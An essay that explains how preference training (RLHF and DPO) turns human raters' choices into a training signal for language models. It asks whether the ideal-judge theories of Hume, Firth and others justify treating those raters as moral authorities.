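# Ideal observers, competent judges and the case for training AI on human ratings

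## How human ratings become a training signal

Preference training adjusts an AI system using people's choices between its outputs. Developers apply it to large language models, the programs that power chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude and generate text by predicting what is likely to come next. A rater, someone a developer or its contractor pays to compare or score outputs, reads two responses to the same request and picks the better one. Developers turn thousands of these choices into a numerical signal and use it to train the model, which changes how the model answers everyone who uses it.

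Some of the choices raters make depend on grammar or relevance. Others are effectively moral judgments, such as how candid to be with a frightened person or when a request is too harmful to help with. A family of views in moral philosophy, ideal-judge theories for short, seems to offer a reason to let hired raters settle such questions, because these views tie what is right or good to the verdicts of judges who meet stated conditions. David Hume gave the classic early version in the eighteenth century, writing about taste in the arts, and the American philosophers Roderick Firth and John Rawls developed moral versions in the early 1950s. Whether these theories support preference training depends partly on how the training process uses the ratings.

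### One comparison

After its first stage of training, on an enormous body of text, a language model reproduces the patterns in that text. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give an example of why this isn't enough. Developers may want a model to know about a misconception that half of all people hold, but they don't want it to assert the misconception in half of its answers. Someone therefore has to select the wanted behaviour from everything the model could do.

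*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) is a well-known early account of this process. It describes how OpenAI made InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Developers have added a great deal since, but the basic steps are still recognisable. About 40 contractors first wrote example answers to prompts (the text a user types in), and the researchers trained an existing model, GPT-3, to imitate those answers. This reference model was the starting point for the later stages, beginning with comparisons of answers.

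Suppose a prompt reads: my sister loves her wedding dress, I think it's awful, and she has asked for my opinion. Response A recommends calling the dress beautiful. Response B recommends an honest answer, gently put, while there is still time to change the dress. A rater reads both and picks B. (On the InstructGPT project the rater would have ranked between four and nine responses in one go, because a ranking of four contains six pairs and a ranking of nine contains thirty-six.)

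The pick now becomes one data point for a reward model. This is a second network, usually a copy of the language model with its last layer replaced, which takes in a prompt and a response and puts out a single number, the score. To connect scores with picks, developers mostly use a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Write $r(x, y)$ for the score of response $y$ to prompt $x$. The Bradley–Terry model assumes that the probability of a rater preferring $y$ to $y'$ is

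$$P(y \succ y' \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y')\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}.$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If B scores 1.4 and A scores 0.4, the gap is 1, and $1/(1 + e^{-1})$ is about 0.73, so the reward model predicts that a rater will pick B 73% of the time. Equal scores give 50%, a gap of 2 gives 88%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%.

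Fitting the reward model means adjusting it to make the raters' actual picks as probable as possible. With the gap at 1, a rater who picks B causes only a small correction, because the model already gave that pick a high probability. A rater who picks A causes a correction nearly three times as large, in the opposite direction. If this pair were the only data and 73 raters in 100 picked B, the fitting would settle on a gap of about 1. In practice, the reward model is trained on tens of thousands of prompts, about 33,000 for InstructGPT, and its scores have to fit the picks on all of them at once. This also lets it score responses no rater has read.

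### What a score can and cannot carry

Only differences between scores enter the formula. Rafailov and colleagues show that adding the same amount to the score of every response to a given prompt changes none of the predicted picks. The scale therefore has no natural zero, and a score of 1.4 doesn't show whether B is a good answer. If A and B were both dreadful, the rater would still pick one. Ouyang and colleagues shifted their scores so that the example answers the contractors had written averaged zero.

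The Bradley–Terry formula also gives the probability that people prefer one response to another but not the extent of their preference, as *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset* (2024) points out. This is awkward for moral questions because the gap in scores doesn't show how much a fault matters. A clumsy phrase that nearly every reader dislikes can produce a wide gap, while a serious wrong that divides raters produces a narrow one.

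We also can't tell from a 73% preference for B why the other 27% of judgments went against it. Each rater may waver, or 27 raters in 100 may firmly believe that one should never spoil a sister's happiness. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) describes the usual assumption that a single stable preference lies behind the data and that disagreement is noise around it.

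Real raters often disagree. The InstructGPT contractors agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. (The similarity to the 73% above is a coincidence, since two independent raters who each pick B with probability 0.73 would agree only about 61% of the time.) InstructGPT's reward models predicted raters' picks with 72.4% accuracy, roughly as often as one rater matched another, and with 69.6% accuracy for groups of raters whose picks were not used to fit the models. These are quite good results as forecasts of what this sort of person will choose.

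### From scores to behaviour

Next the researchers train the language model itself, which at this stage goes by the name of the policy. The policy writes responses to prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm nudges the policy toward responses that score higher. Hence the name of the whole procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. The quantity to maximise is

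$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,r(x,y)\,] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big),$$

where $\pi$ is the policy, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ the reference model, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the policy's probabilities have drifted from where they began. The constant $\beta$ sets the price of drifting. Rafailov and colleagues give the reasons for charging one. The reward model is accurate only for text resembling what raters saw, and a policy free to roam would leave that territory. It might also collapse into giving one high-scoring answer over and over.

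In theory, this problem has an exact solution. The best policy multiplies each response's probability under the reference model by $\exp(r/\beta)$, then rescales the results so that they sum to one. In the wedding dress example, if the reference model is equally likely to produce A and B and $\beta = 1$, the score gap of 1 makes B about 2.7 times as likely as A. Between the two, the policy therefore picks B 73% of the time, just as the raters did. With $\beta = 0.25$, B is about 55 times as likely and the policy picks it 98% of the time. The raters split roughly three to one, but the model hardly ever gives the minority's answer because of $\beta$, a technical setting that no rater chose.

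Direct preference optimization, or DPO, reaches a similar end by a shorter road. Rafailov and colleagues turned the exact solution around, so that a response's score is expressed through the policy's own probabilities:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

The last term depends only on the prompt. Bradley–Terry uses only the difference between two scores for the same prompt, so that term cancels and training doesn't need a separate reward model. One can train the policy directly on the picks by raising the probability of B and lowering that of A relative to the reference model, with larger steps where the policy currently has the pair in the wrong order. In experiments on models of up to 6 billion parameters, this did as well as or better than existing methods.

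*TLRS-DPO* (2026) calls DPO the foundation of modern preference alignment methods. How closely DPO matches RLHF is an open technical question, and *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) treats the two as equivalent only under certain conditions. The difference matters little for the moral question, because DPO removes the separate reward model but keeps both the raters' choices and the Bradley–Terry assumption.

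Training on human ratings has a large effect. InstructGPT's raters preferred its answers to those of the original GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time, and they even preferred a version with 1.3 billion parameters to a GPT-3 with 175 billion. Because raters' preferences were also the measure of success, these results show that preference training gives people like these raters more of what they pick.

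### Four decisions behind every rating

Someone has to recruit raters and decide what they will look at. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, identifies four decisions that designers of any such process have to make: whom to select, what to tell them, how to check them and how to combine their answers. The rater pipeline is the whole process, from recruitment to the combined result.

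In 2022, OpenAI chose contractors who did well on a screening test to serve as raters. The researchers wrote detailed instructions and settled doubtful cases in a shared chat room. They told raters to put helpfulness first when producing training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. To check the ratings, they measured agreement among raters. Many developers also compare raters' answers with gold labels, which are answers the designers fix in advance. To save money, OpenAI sent most comparisons to a single contractor, so it rarely had to combine ratings.

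Such decisions affect how the model behaves. InstructGPT often hedged. Asked what happens when a cannonball is fired at a pumpkin, it listed unpredictable factors when "the pumpkin would explode" would have been enough. Ouyang and colleagues suspect the cause was their own instructions, which told raters to reward epistemic humility, or openness about the limits of one's knowledge. On this account, raters favoured hedged answers, the reward model picked up the pattern, and the policy learned to hedge. Ouyang and colleagues therefore count themselves, along with the raters, among the people whose preferences shaped the model.

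### Who does the judging now

Frontier developers still use human comparisons, though now alongside other sources of judgment. Coyne describes RLHF as the dominant method and DPO as increasingly popular. Anthropic reports in its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 that it engages workers through data platforms for "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing". It doesn't say there how many workers it engages or how many of the comparisons that shape the model come from people.

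A growing share of the feedback comes from AI systems. A language model compares the responses, guided by a written text, and people contribute only that text. Anthropic has worked this way since 2023, under the name Constitutional AI. In January 2026 it introduced a new constitution, a long document describing the values it wants its model Claude to have. According to the announcement, Claude uses the document to generate several kinds of training data, including rankings of possible responses. Anthropic treats the constitution as the final authority on how Claude should behave, and it sought comments on the draft from outside experts in fields such as law, philosophy and theology. Developers can also combine human and AI feedback. According to the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.5*, the later training of that model used both.

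The human work has meanwhile shifted toward skilled professionals. bianet's *Humans in the machine* describes brokers such as Mercor, Surge and Outlier that supply lawyers, programmers, bankers and journalists to developers including OpenAI and Meta. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is to teach AI to replace them", 2026) reports that about 30,000 professionals a week work through Mercor, and that OpenAI and Anthropic have both been clients. The figure comes from Mercor, which has an incentive to report a high number.

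According to the same article, the work changed because chatbots trained on ratings had become good at sounding clever without becoming reliable. Programming was the exception, because a computer can check whether code runs. No such test exists for a financial analysis or an advertisement, so developers have spent billions of dollars on professionals who write out what a good one looks like. One of them, a writer called Katya in the article, spent hours on each task, writing a question, an ideal answer and a detailed list of what made the answer ideal. Nobody told her whose model the work was for. In her next job, which was closer to the older kind of rating, she assessed conversations between a chatbot and its users for tone and for how well the chatbot had followed instructions.

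The judges now include crowd workers who make comparisons, specialists who write criteria, and company staff who write principles that a model applies. Anthropic, at least, has not made the exact proportions public, and they probably change from one model to the next.

### Why the signal needs a justification

A fitted score summarises what certain people chose under certain conditions. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk call a preference label "a situated record of comparative judgment". In the wedding-dress case, the rater may have picked B because honesty matters between sisters, because B was better laid out, or because her own wedding went badly, and the data point would be the same. *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment* (2025) notes that the reward assumed to lie behind the picks is unobservable, and that Bradley–Terry uses only the observed picks.

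*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that the dominant practice treats preferences as an adequate representation of human values, although people construct their preferences from reasons and values that their choices alone leave out. It also cites a 2018 result by Armstrong and Mindermann. Even if we favour simpler explanations, a person's behaviour cannot rule out the absurd hypothesis that she is working against her own preferences, so some assumption about how choices relate to what is worth choosing has to come from outside the data.

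A developer who only wants a product that customers like doesn't need a deeper justification for training on human ratings. The need is greater when the model advises people on what they owe each other or decides which requests are too harmful to grant. Ouyang and colleagues expressly declined to claim that their raters, their customers or they themselves were the right source of preferences. Coyne finds that later developers rarely state what role raters' judgments play.

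Ideal-judge theories would supply the missing justification. These theories hold that the verdicts of well-placed judges set or reveal moral standards. The argument is that raters whom a developer has carefully selected, instructed and checked are such judges, or come close enough, so a model trained on their choices is guided by the moral standard itself or by good evidence of it.

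## Hume's true judges

Hume's *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757) is mostly about poems and plays. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume's Aesthetics*, Hume wrote it in some haste after he withdrew two essays, on suicide and on the immortality of the soul, from a planned volume and his publisher found the remainder too slim to bind. He corrected its wording for the next twenty years but never changed its argument.

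Hume begins with a puzzle about taste. He thinks beauty is a feeling in the person who reads or looks, and a feeling doesn't represent anything outside itself. A thousand people can therefore have different feelings about a poem without any of them being mistaken, whereas only one of a thousand different opinions about a matter of fact is true. It seems to follow that we should all keep to our own taste and leave other people's alone.

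Nobody believes this when the gap is wide, however. Hume compares John Milton with John Ogilby, a minor poet and translator of the same century. Anyone who called them equals would seem as absurd to him as someone who thought a molehill as high as Tenerife. (He says the same of John Bunyan and Joseph Addison. That example has aged badly, since plenty of readers would now put Bunyan, the one he looked down on, first.)

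Hume's solution is to compare taste to the bodily senses. A man with a fever doesn't trust his palate, and a man with jaundice doesn't judge colours. We call the colour a thing has in daylight, to a healthy eye, its real colour, even if colour exists only in the senses. Hume thinks some qualities in a poem likewise please human beings naturally, and a reader who feels nothing usually has some defect or is reading in bad conditions. As evidence, he cites lasting admiration. Homer, he says, pleased Athens and Rome two thousand years ago and still pleases Paris and London, despite all the changes of government, religion and language.

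### The key and the leather thong

Hume uses a story from *Don Quixote* to explain what better taste consists in. Sancho Panza boasts that good judgment in wine runs in his family. Two of his kinsmen once tasted a supposedly excellent wine from a large cask. One said it was good apart from a slight taste of leather, and the other said it was good apart from a slight taste of iron. People laughed at both of them until someone emptied the cask and found an old key on a leather thong at the bottom.

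The story illustrates what Hume calls delicacy, the ability to notice everything and pick out every ingredient in a mixture. The kinsmen's reactions were their own feelings, but they depended on something in the wine that everyone else had missed. Hume adds that their palates would have been just as fine if nobody had emptied the cask and found the key, which only made it possible to prove how fine they were.

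In criticism, Hume has general rules of art settle disputes, as the key in the cask does in his story of the wine tasters. These rules are observations about which qualities please or displease people when they appear alone and in a strong form. A bad critic may accept such a rule because he has felt its force in other works. If we can then show him that the same quality is present, more faintly, in the work he misjudged, he has to admit that the fault is his.

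Christopher MacLachan doubts that the parallel holds. In *Hume and the Standard of Taste* (1986), he notes that Hume altered Cervantes's story, in which one kinsman touches the wine with the tip of his tongue, the other only sniffs it, and nobody laughs. By adding the laughter, Hume turned a tall tale about sensitive noses into a dispute that a minority wins on physical evidence. But a critic who appeals to an accepted rule is using general agreement against a dissenter, whereas the kinsmen were themselves the dissenters and were proved right.

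Windsor (2023), in *Not Circular*, also notes that the key confirmed only the tastes of iron and leather, and that something else has to show that those tastes made the wine worse. Checking the facts can confirm that a rater was right about a false date in a chatbot's answer, but there is no obvious equivalent of the key for a rater who finds the answer unkind.

### Five marks and a fair trial

Delicacy is one of five marks of a true judge, and Hume assigns a particular defect to the lack of each.

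| Mark | What it involves | What happens without it |
|---|---|---|
| Delicate sentiment | Perceiving every quality in a work, however faint or mixed with others | The critic responds only to the most obvious qualities |
| Practice | Long acquaintance with a particular kind of art | The critic judges with confusion and hesitation |
| Comparison | Having weighed works of many kinds and degrees of merit against each other | The critic admires frivolous beauties that are closer to defects |
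| Freedom from prejudice | Judging from the standpoint that the work supposes | Prejudice distorts the critic's natural feelings |
| Strong sense | Seeing how the parts fit together and how well the work serves its purpose | The critic misses beauties of design and reasoning, the highest kind |

Windsor observes that practice and comparison are procedures for improving taste, while good sense and freedom from prejudice belong to reasoning, which leaves only delicacy as peculiar to taste. Comparison matters because even the crudest painting has some brightness of colour that would delight someone who had never seen anything better.

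Freedom from prejudice requires more than having no personal stake in the verdict. A critic who reads a speech written for a foreign audience has to imagine himself as part of that audience, with its interests, opinions and even prejudices. If the work is for the general public, he has to judge as "a man in general" and forget his own circumstances as far as he can.

Someone with all five marks can still judge badly on a given day. Hume treats judging a work as an experiment, and he compares our finer feelings to small springs that the least disturbance puts out of order. The critic needs a suitable time and place, a serene mind, collected thoughts and proper attention to the object. Any important work also needs more than one reading. A first reading brings "a flutter or hurry of thought" that confuses the feeling, which is clearly relevant to raters who work quickly. A first reading also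 favours showy writing that soon becomes tiresome.

### The joint verdict

Hume thinks the principles of taste are nearly the same in everyone, but that most people have at least one of these defects. True judges are therefore rare even in the most cultivated ages. Where they exist, their "joint verdict" is "the true standard of taste and beauty", so no single critic sets the standard. On the reading in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this verdict is a consensus of qualified judges over time and from several cultures, which may differ from what the critics of one generation like.

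Hume thinks true judges can blamelessly disagree because of their temperaments or the manners of their age and country. Temperament can lead a reader to love Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and perhaps Tacitus at fifty, or lead one person to prefer the sublime and another raillery. Manners explain why a modern reader needs some effort to accept princesses who fetch their own water, and why French and English audiences of Hume's day didn't enjoy a comedy by Terence in which the woman at the centre of the plot never comes on stage. No standard can decide between such preferences. They affect how warmly a judge praises a work, but they wouldn't lead a judge to rank Ogilby as Milton's equal.

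Critics can't excuse every disagreement this way. When two of them differ, Hume expects that one will usually lack practice or delicacy, or be prejudiced. The difference is blameless only if neither has a defect. Hume would therefore want to know whether the raters who chose to praise the wedding dress had missed something, which the percentage who chose that answer can't show.

Hume's interpreters disagree about how far true judges would converge. James Shelley and Timothy Costelloe take them to be ideal critics who never disagree. Others think Hume meant real people with unavoidable leanings, and his remarks about Ovid and Horace seem to support this reading. According to *The Chief Business of the True Judges in Hume's Standard of Taste* (2024), the joint verdict is the standard because it includes blameless differences, not because the judges converge.

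### Finding the judges

An old objection to Hume's account is that it is circular, because good art is whatever true judges approve, and true judges seem to be the people who approve good art. Hume himself asks where such critics are to be found and how we can tell them from pretenders. He replies that these "are questions of fact, not of sentiment". People may dispute whether a particular critic has good sense and is free from prejudice, but they can argue about it as they do about other facts, with the best evidence they have and some patience toward those who disagree. Hume thinks it is enough to show that some people's taste is better than others', even if it is hard to say whose.

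This reply works for most of the marks. We can find out that a critic reasons badly, has read only two epics or is related to the author without first deciding which epics are good. Delicacy is harder to check this way. It means sensitivity to the qualities that really are beauties or blemishes, so we seem to need to know which those are before we can tell who has it. Peter Kivy suggested in 1967 that we look for general emotional sensitivity instead, since people who have that are likely to have delicate taste too. Windsor answers that Hume recommends cultivating taste as a remedy for excessively strong passions, which suggests that people with such passions don't already have delicate taste.

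Windsor's own solution relies on the test of time. Lasting admiration picks out great works without help from true judges, we derive the rules of art from those works, and we use the rules to find the critics with delicate taste. This breaks the circle if the test of time is reliable, which Windsor admits is open to doubt. Caravaggio fell out of favour in the mid-seventeenth century and regained his reputation only in the early twentieth, which historians usually credit to a critic. Hume's list of enduring works is also narrowly Western.

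In any case, chatbot answers to personal questions have no centuries of admiration behind them. Another defender of Hume, Jeffrey Wieand, argues that true judges might determine what is beautiful even if we had no good way of identifying them. That may be right, but it doesn't help a developer who has to decide whom to hire. (Rawls would later build a guard against circularity into his own definition of a competent judge.)

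Another problem is that Hume seems to offer two standards, rules and judges. He says we naturally look for "a rule" to reconcile people's feelings or "at least, a decision" that confirms one and condemns another. Costelloe takes the rules to be the real standard, but Hume states hardly any in the essay, and he lets feeling overrule them. The Italian poet Ariosto pleases readers in spite of his improbable plots and constant interruptions. If readers enjoyed those features themselves, Hume says, they couldn't be faults, and critics would have to give up the rule against them.

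Windsor's explanation, which fits the text well, is that a rule covers one feature at a time and helps to show who is perceptive, while only a judge can weigh all the features together. In Caravaggio's *The Supper at Emmaus*, one disciple's receding hand is too large. Noticing this is evidence of a good eye, but not much evidence of how good the painting is. Designers of a rater pipeline use gold labels in a similar way, as a few fixed answers for checking people whose judgments will go far beyond them. But Hume's rules are supposed to come from the experience of many nations and ages, while the designers write the gold labels themselves.

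### Why care what true judges enjoy?

Someone who prefers ballads to Milton may accept Hume's account of true judges and still ask why it should matter to her, since she isn't a true judge and doesn't share their pleasures. Jerrold Levinson called this the real problem with Hume's standard. *Levinson on the Aesthetic Ideal* (Riggle, 2013) sets out Levinson's answer. He holds that an artwork's value lies in its capacity to give rewarding experiences to ideal critics, the people able to appreciate fully the masterpieces that have stood the test of time. He thinks these critics have access to all the beauty there is, so anyone who wants aesthetic value has a reason to bring her own taste closer to theirs.

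Levinson later worried that this would make everyone's taste the same, when a person's taste is part of who she is. He replied that ideal critics would still have different histories, different favourites among equally good works and different experiences of the same work. Riggle finds these replies weak because Levinson defines an aesthetic personality as a set of preferences, so two people who reach the same preferences by different routes have the same personality. Kieran (2008) argues in *Why Ideal Critics are Not Ideal* that our responses to art depend so much on our character and life story that we are unlikely to know how an ideal version of ourselves would respond.

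Levinson's answer is harder to apply to morality, because he appeals to the rewards of improving one's taste. Being honest with a sister about her dress may bring no reward. A person who asks why she should care that good judges favour honesty needs a reason to think they are right, or that their approval binds her.

### From taste to conduct

Hume comes closest to this question when he discusses ancient poets. He thinks readers shouldn't mind kings who cook their own dinners, because that is an innocent difference in manners. But he considers Homer's poems flawed because they present cruel heroes without any sign of blame. "I cannot, nor is it proper I should, enter into such sentiments," he writes.

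Hume's condemnation of Homer's murderous heroes appears to contradict his demand that critics adopt the standpoint of the intended audience, since Homer's audience presumably shared Homer's morals. Winegar (2011), in *Good Sense, Art, and Morality in Hume's 'Of the Standard of Taste'*, argues that good sense removes the contradiction. The prejudice Hume objects to is obstinate or rash, like dismissing a play because its kings cook their own meals. Condemning murderous heroes isn't rash, because we have a moral standard for judging them.

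If Winegar is right, the judges bring this moral standard to the poem rather than creating it through their joint verdict. Hume describes a reader who is confident that his moral standard is correct and won't set it aside to please any writer. Hume doesn't explain in the essay what justifies this confidence, and Homer's first listeners may have been just as sure of their own standard.

He also warns that some apparent moral agreement comes only from language. Everyone praises virtue because the word already implies praise. Homer presents Ulysses as a model of prudence and has him lie needlessly, while the French writer Fénelon has Ulysses's son risk his life rather than depart from the truth. Raters could likewise all accept an instruction to be honest and kind and still disagree about the wedding dress.

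Hume gives his account of moral judgment itself in the *Treatise of Human Nature* and the second *Enquiry*. He argues that people who call someone's behaviour vicious expect everyone listening to share their feeling, so they have to set aside their private interests and judge from what he calls a general point of view. Much of the feeling comes from sympathy with other people's pleasures and pains. The same shift of viewpoint lets us admire an enemy city's fortifications for their strength even though we want them destroyed.

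Hume's general point of view resembles the true judge's freedom from prejudice, but he seems to expect it of anyone who uses moral language, whereas true judges are rare. That makes it a more promising model for ordinary raters. Whether it amounts to an ideal-judge theory is less clear. Sayre-McCord (1994), in *On Why Hume's "General Point of View" Isn't Ideal–and Shouldn't Be*, argues against the tempting view that a fully informed ideal observer is at the centre of Hume's moral theory. Ben-Moshe, in *Hume's General Point of View*, reconstructs the theory partly on the model of the essay's qualified judges, as a "modest ideal observer theory". The observers are spectators who have sympathised with at least some of the people in the circles a person's actions affect, and they have to construct the general point of view together.

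## Firth's ideal observer

Unlike Hume's true judges, who are rare but human, the observer in Firth's *Ethical Absolutism and the Ideal Observer* (1952) is imaginary and knows far more than any human being could. Firth also asked a different question from Hume. He wanted to know what people mean when they call an act right or wrong, and he answered with an analysis, a sentence intended to mean the same as the moral statement without using moral words.

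On this analysis, "x is right" means that "any ideal observer would react to x in such and such a way" under certain conditions. The phrase "such and such a way" leaves open which reaction matters, and approval is the natural choice. We must be able to describe the reaction in psychological terms, because if it were the judgment that x is right, the analysis would use the word "right" to explain that same word.

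### A claim about a being that need not exist

Firth's analysis is dispositional, meaning it concerns how something would behave in certain circumstances. A glass is fragile if it would break when struck, even if nobody ever strikes it. Similarly, an act can be right because an ideal observer would approve of it, although no such observer has ever existed. An atheist can accept this as easily as a believer, even though Firth wrote that any plausible description of the observer "will be a partial description of God". Ben-Moshe's *A Defense of Modest Ideal Observer Theory* cites this remark against him.

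Firth's analysis refers to "any" ideal observer, and it makes sense only as a statement about how such an observer would react if there were one. If it were about ideal observers who actually exist, and there are none, it would be true both that all of them approve of murder and that all of them disapprove of it, just as a childless woman can truthfully say that all her children are doctors.

The analysis is also absolutist, because its meaning doesn't depend on who is speaking. If "x is right" meant "I approve of x", I could call an act right, you could call it wrong, and we could both be telling the truth, because each of us would be describing our own feelings. Firth's analysis contains no "I" or "my society", so we would be making incompatible claims about how an ideal observer would react. *Absolutist-Dispositional Meta-Ethics and Genuine Moral Disagreement* (2022) argues that this combination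 of features lets Firth explain how people genuinely disagree about morality, which is difficult for theories that tie moral truth to somebody's state of mind.

One can use the ideal observer without accepting Firth's claim about meaning. Ben-Moshe does so, following the American philosopher Richard Brandt, who in 1959 used a similar figure mainly as a standard of correctness for moral judgments. This use is easier to defend, since many people seem to know what "wrong" means without having thought about an all-knowing spectator.

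### Six characteristics

Firth described the observer by looking at the grounds on which we already reject people's moral judgments. Suppose a man says his sister was wrong to move their mother into a care home. He may not know that their mother had twice left the gas on. Or he may know this but never have pictured what it was like for his sister to get up four times a night. He may have expected to inherit the house, which the family had to sell to pay the fees, or he may still be angry with his sister about something from their childhood. He may have said the opposite last month, though nothing about the case has changed since, or he may be drunk.

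None of these complaints applies to Firth's observer. It is omniscient about non-moral facts and omnipercipient, able to imagine vividly how things are for everyone involved. It is disinterested, with no personal stake in the outcome, and dispassionate, so jealousy or resentment toward particular people doesn't distort its reactions. It is consistent, always reacting the same way to the same act, and otherwise normal.

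Firth's ideal observer knows everything, so Firth doesn't have to say which facts are relevant to whether an act is right. That is partly a moral question. Some people think it matters that a thief was hungry, and others don't. Wikipedia's *Ideal observer theory* suggests a sensible limit on the observer's knowledge, since nobody needs to know about a geological event in another solar system to judge a theft. But writing that limit into the definition would require deciding which facts are relevant. Knowing about the geological event does no harm, because it presumably makes no difference to the observer's reaction.

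Firth does have to exclude moral facts from what the observer knows. If the observer knew which acts were right and approved of them for that reason, "x is right" would mean that a being who knows whether x is right would approve of x, and we would have to understand rightness before we could understand the definition. Firth's observer instead knows facts such as that the mother left the gas on and how frightened she is of moving. On Firth's analysis, the observer's reaction to these facts determines whether the daughter did right.

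The requirement that the observer be otherwise normal is vague but important. Being disinterested only rules out a personal stake, so a disinterested being could know and imagine everything and still feel no concern for the mother or the daughter. Firth seems to need "normal" to include ordinary human feeling.

Some later philosophers openly require the observer to be benevolent or virtuous. Campbell (2018) holds that moral value consists in eliciting a suitable response from a spectator who is properly informed, rational and benevolent. Kawall, in *Virtue Theory and Ideal Observers*, holds that an act is right if an unimpaired, fully informed and virtuous observer would deem it right. A callous being can't meet these definitions. But benevolence and virtue look like moral notions, so the definitions may again be circular, and Kawall acknowledged in *On the Moral Epistemology of Ideal Observer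 Theories* (2006) that his version needs an independent account of the virtues.

### Might ideal observers disagree?

Brandt objected in 1955 that two ideal observers might react differently to the same act. People's feelings depend on their upbringing as well as on what they know, and removing someone's ignorance and prejudice needn't remove the effects of that upbringing. Brandt had found a possible example while studying the ethics of the Hopi people of Arizona. Children there sometimes kept birds on strings and played with them so roughly that the birds seldom lived long, and the adults he asked didn't seem to object. Brandt did object, and he could find no difference in beliefs about the birds that would explain the disagreement. Requiring the observer to be normal doesn't resolve it, because each attitude is normal in its own community.

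Because Firth's formula refers to "any" ideal observer, an act is right only if all ideal observers would approve of it, and wrong only if all would disapprove. If one would approve and another would disapprove, the act is neither right nor wrong. This result is the same for every speaker, so Firth can keep his absolutism, but two people arguing about the birds would both be mistaken. If ideal observers differed widely enough, hardly any moral statement would be true.

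There are ways to avoid this result, but each has a drawback. We could say that a person's moral statements concern only observers with an upbringing like hers. "Wrong" would then mean one thing when Brandt said it and another when a Hopi parent did, which is the relativism Firth wanted to avoid. We could instead add characteristics until all the observers agreed. That would be arbitrary unless we had some reason for the additions besides wanting agreement.

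Thomas Carson, whom Ben-Moshe quotes, took an intermediate view in 1984. He argued that if ideal observers would share attitudes on only some moral issues, then only some moral questions have objectively correct answers. This seems to me the natural fallback for an ideal observer theorist, although the definition of the observer doesn't show how many questions have answers. On his view, a panel of perfect raters could still disagree about some prompts.

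### Predicting an all-knowing being

Even if ideal observers would all agree, we might not know what they would agree on. Sayre-McCord makes this point in arguing against reading Hume as an ideal observer theorist. An all-knowing observer would take into account subtle and distant effects of acts that no human being can trace. He concludes that people who earnestly tried to work out the observer's reactions would still reach different answers, and so would have no common standard to coordinate their judgments.

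Kawall replies that we only need to predict the observer's reactions, which we can do without sharing its point of view. People can predict how a bat will behave without being able to navigate by echo. Firth's theory concerns what makes moral statements true. It doesn't tell anyone to make decisions by imagining that she is omniscient, and we can use whatever methods work to find out which moral statements are true. One method is talking to other people, who often notice prejudices in us that we can't see.

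Kawall also considers the worry that the observer might react to facts we would never think of. For example, its attitude to a white lie might depend on the weather on a planet of Alpha Centauri. He grants that this is possible but sees no reason to believe it, because good people don't treat such facts as relevant. His example is Dorothy Day, who co-founded the Catholic Worker movement and opened a house for homeless people in New York in 1933. She knew a great deal about poverty and thought that relieving it mattered. Kawall says that anyone who claims she would have changed her mind if she had known more has the burden of proof.

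This is convincing for cases like Day's, but most moral disputes are about how much weight to give ordinary facts. The philosopher Margaret Urban Walker asks how we are to imagine what would seem important to God among everything God sees. The brother and sister may both know about the gas and the sleepless nights and still disagree about the care home. They might also choose different people as moral exemplars.

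We can test a prediction about a bat by watching it, but there is no ideal observer to watch, so we can't measure how often our predictions about the observer are right. Kawall's answer relies on reliabilism, the view that a belief can count as knowledge if a reliable process produced it, even if the believer can't prove the process's reliability. He adds that if knowing something required knowing that we know it, we would face an endless regress. This may well show that people could have moral knowledge if Firth's theory were true. But a developer choosing between two groups of raters who disagree needs to find out which group is reliable, and the theory gives no way to do so.

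### Why its reactions should matter to us

Ben-Moshe thinks that Firth's observer is so detached from human feeling that it is unclear why its decisions should bind or motivate us. Levinson faced a similar problem with Hume's ideal critics, but he could at least promise people more rewarding experiences if they improved their taste.

A defender of Firth could answer that the observer's characteristics come from how we already assess opinions. If the sister dismisses her brother's opinion because he wanted the house, she accepts that a personal stake can spoil a judgment, and she ought to be suspicious of her own opinion when she has a stake too. This is a good reason to correct particular faults but a weaker one to defer to a being with no limits, because we criticise people for missing something important, not for failing to know everything.

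Rankin (2010), in *A Substantive Revision to Firth's Ideal Observer Theory*, proposes making the ideal judge passionate, arguing that passion motivates action and brings moral decisions within human grasp. But some passions, like the brother's old anger, are what Firth wanted to remove. A passionate judge would have to keep the feelings that help people see what matters and drop those that mislead them, and we would need some way to tell the two apart.

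### Adam Smith's impartial spectator

Ben-Moshe's alternative starts from Adam Smith's account, in *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759), of how people learn to judge themselves. We imagine ourselves in another person's situation and approve of his feelings if they match the ones we have there. Other people judge us in the same way, and their reactions teach us to see our conduct from the outside. But we discover that they are sometimes mistaken about us, because they don't know the facts or have something to gain. We therefore imagine a better judge, who is well informed and has no particular connection with anyone involved. Smith calls this judge the impartial spectator and identifies it with conscience.

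Smith thinks we go to this trouble because we want to deserve praise as well as receive it. Ben-Moshe gives the example of a child whose mother praises him for a drawing his brother made. He may enjoy the praise at first, but it will probably stop satisfying him because he didn't make the drawing. Later he may doubt her praise even for his own drawings, since she is his mother, and look for the opinion of someone with no reason to flatter him.

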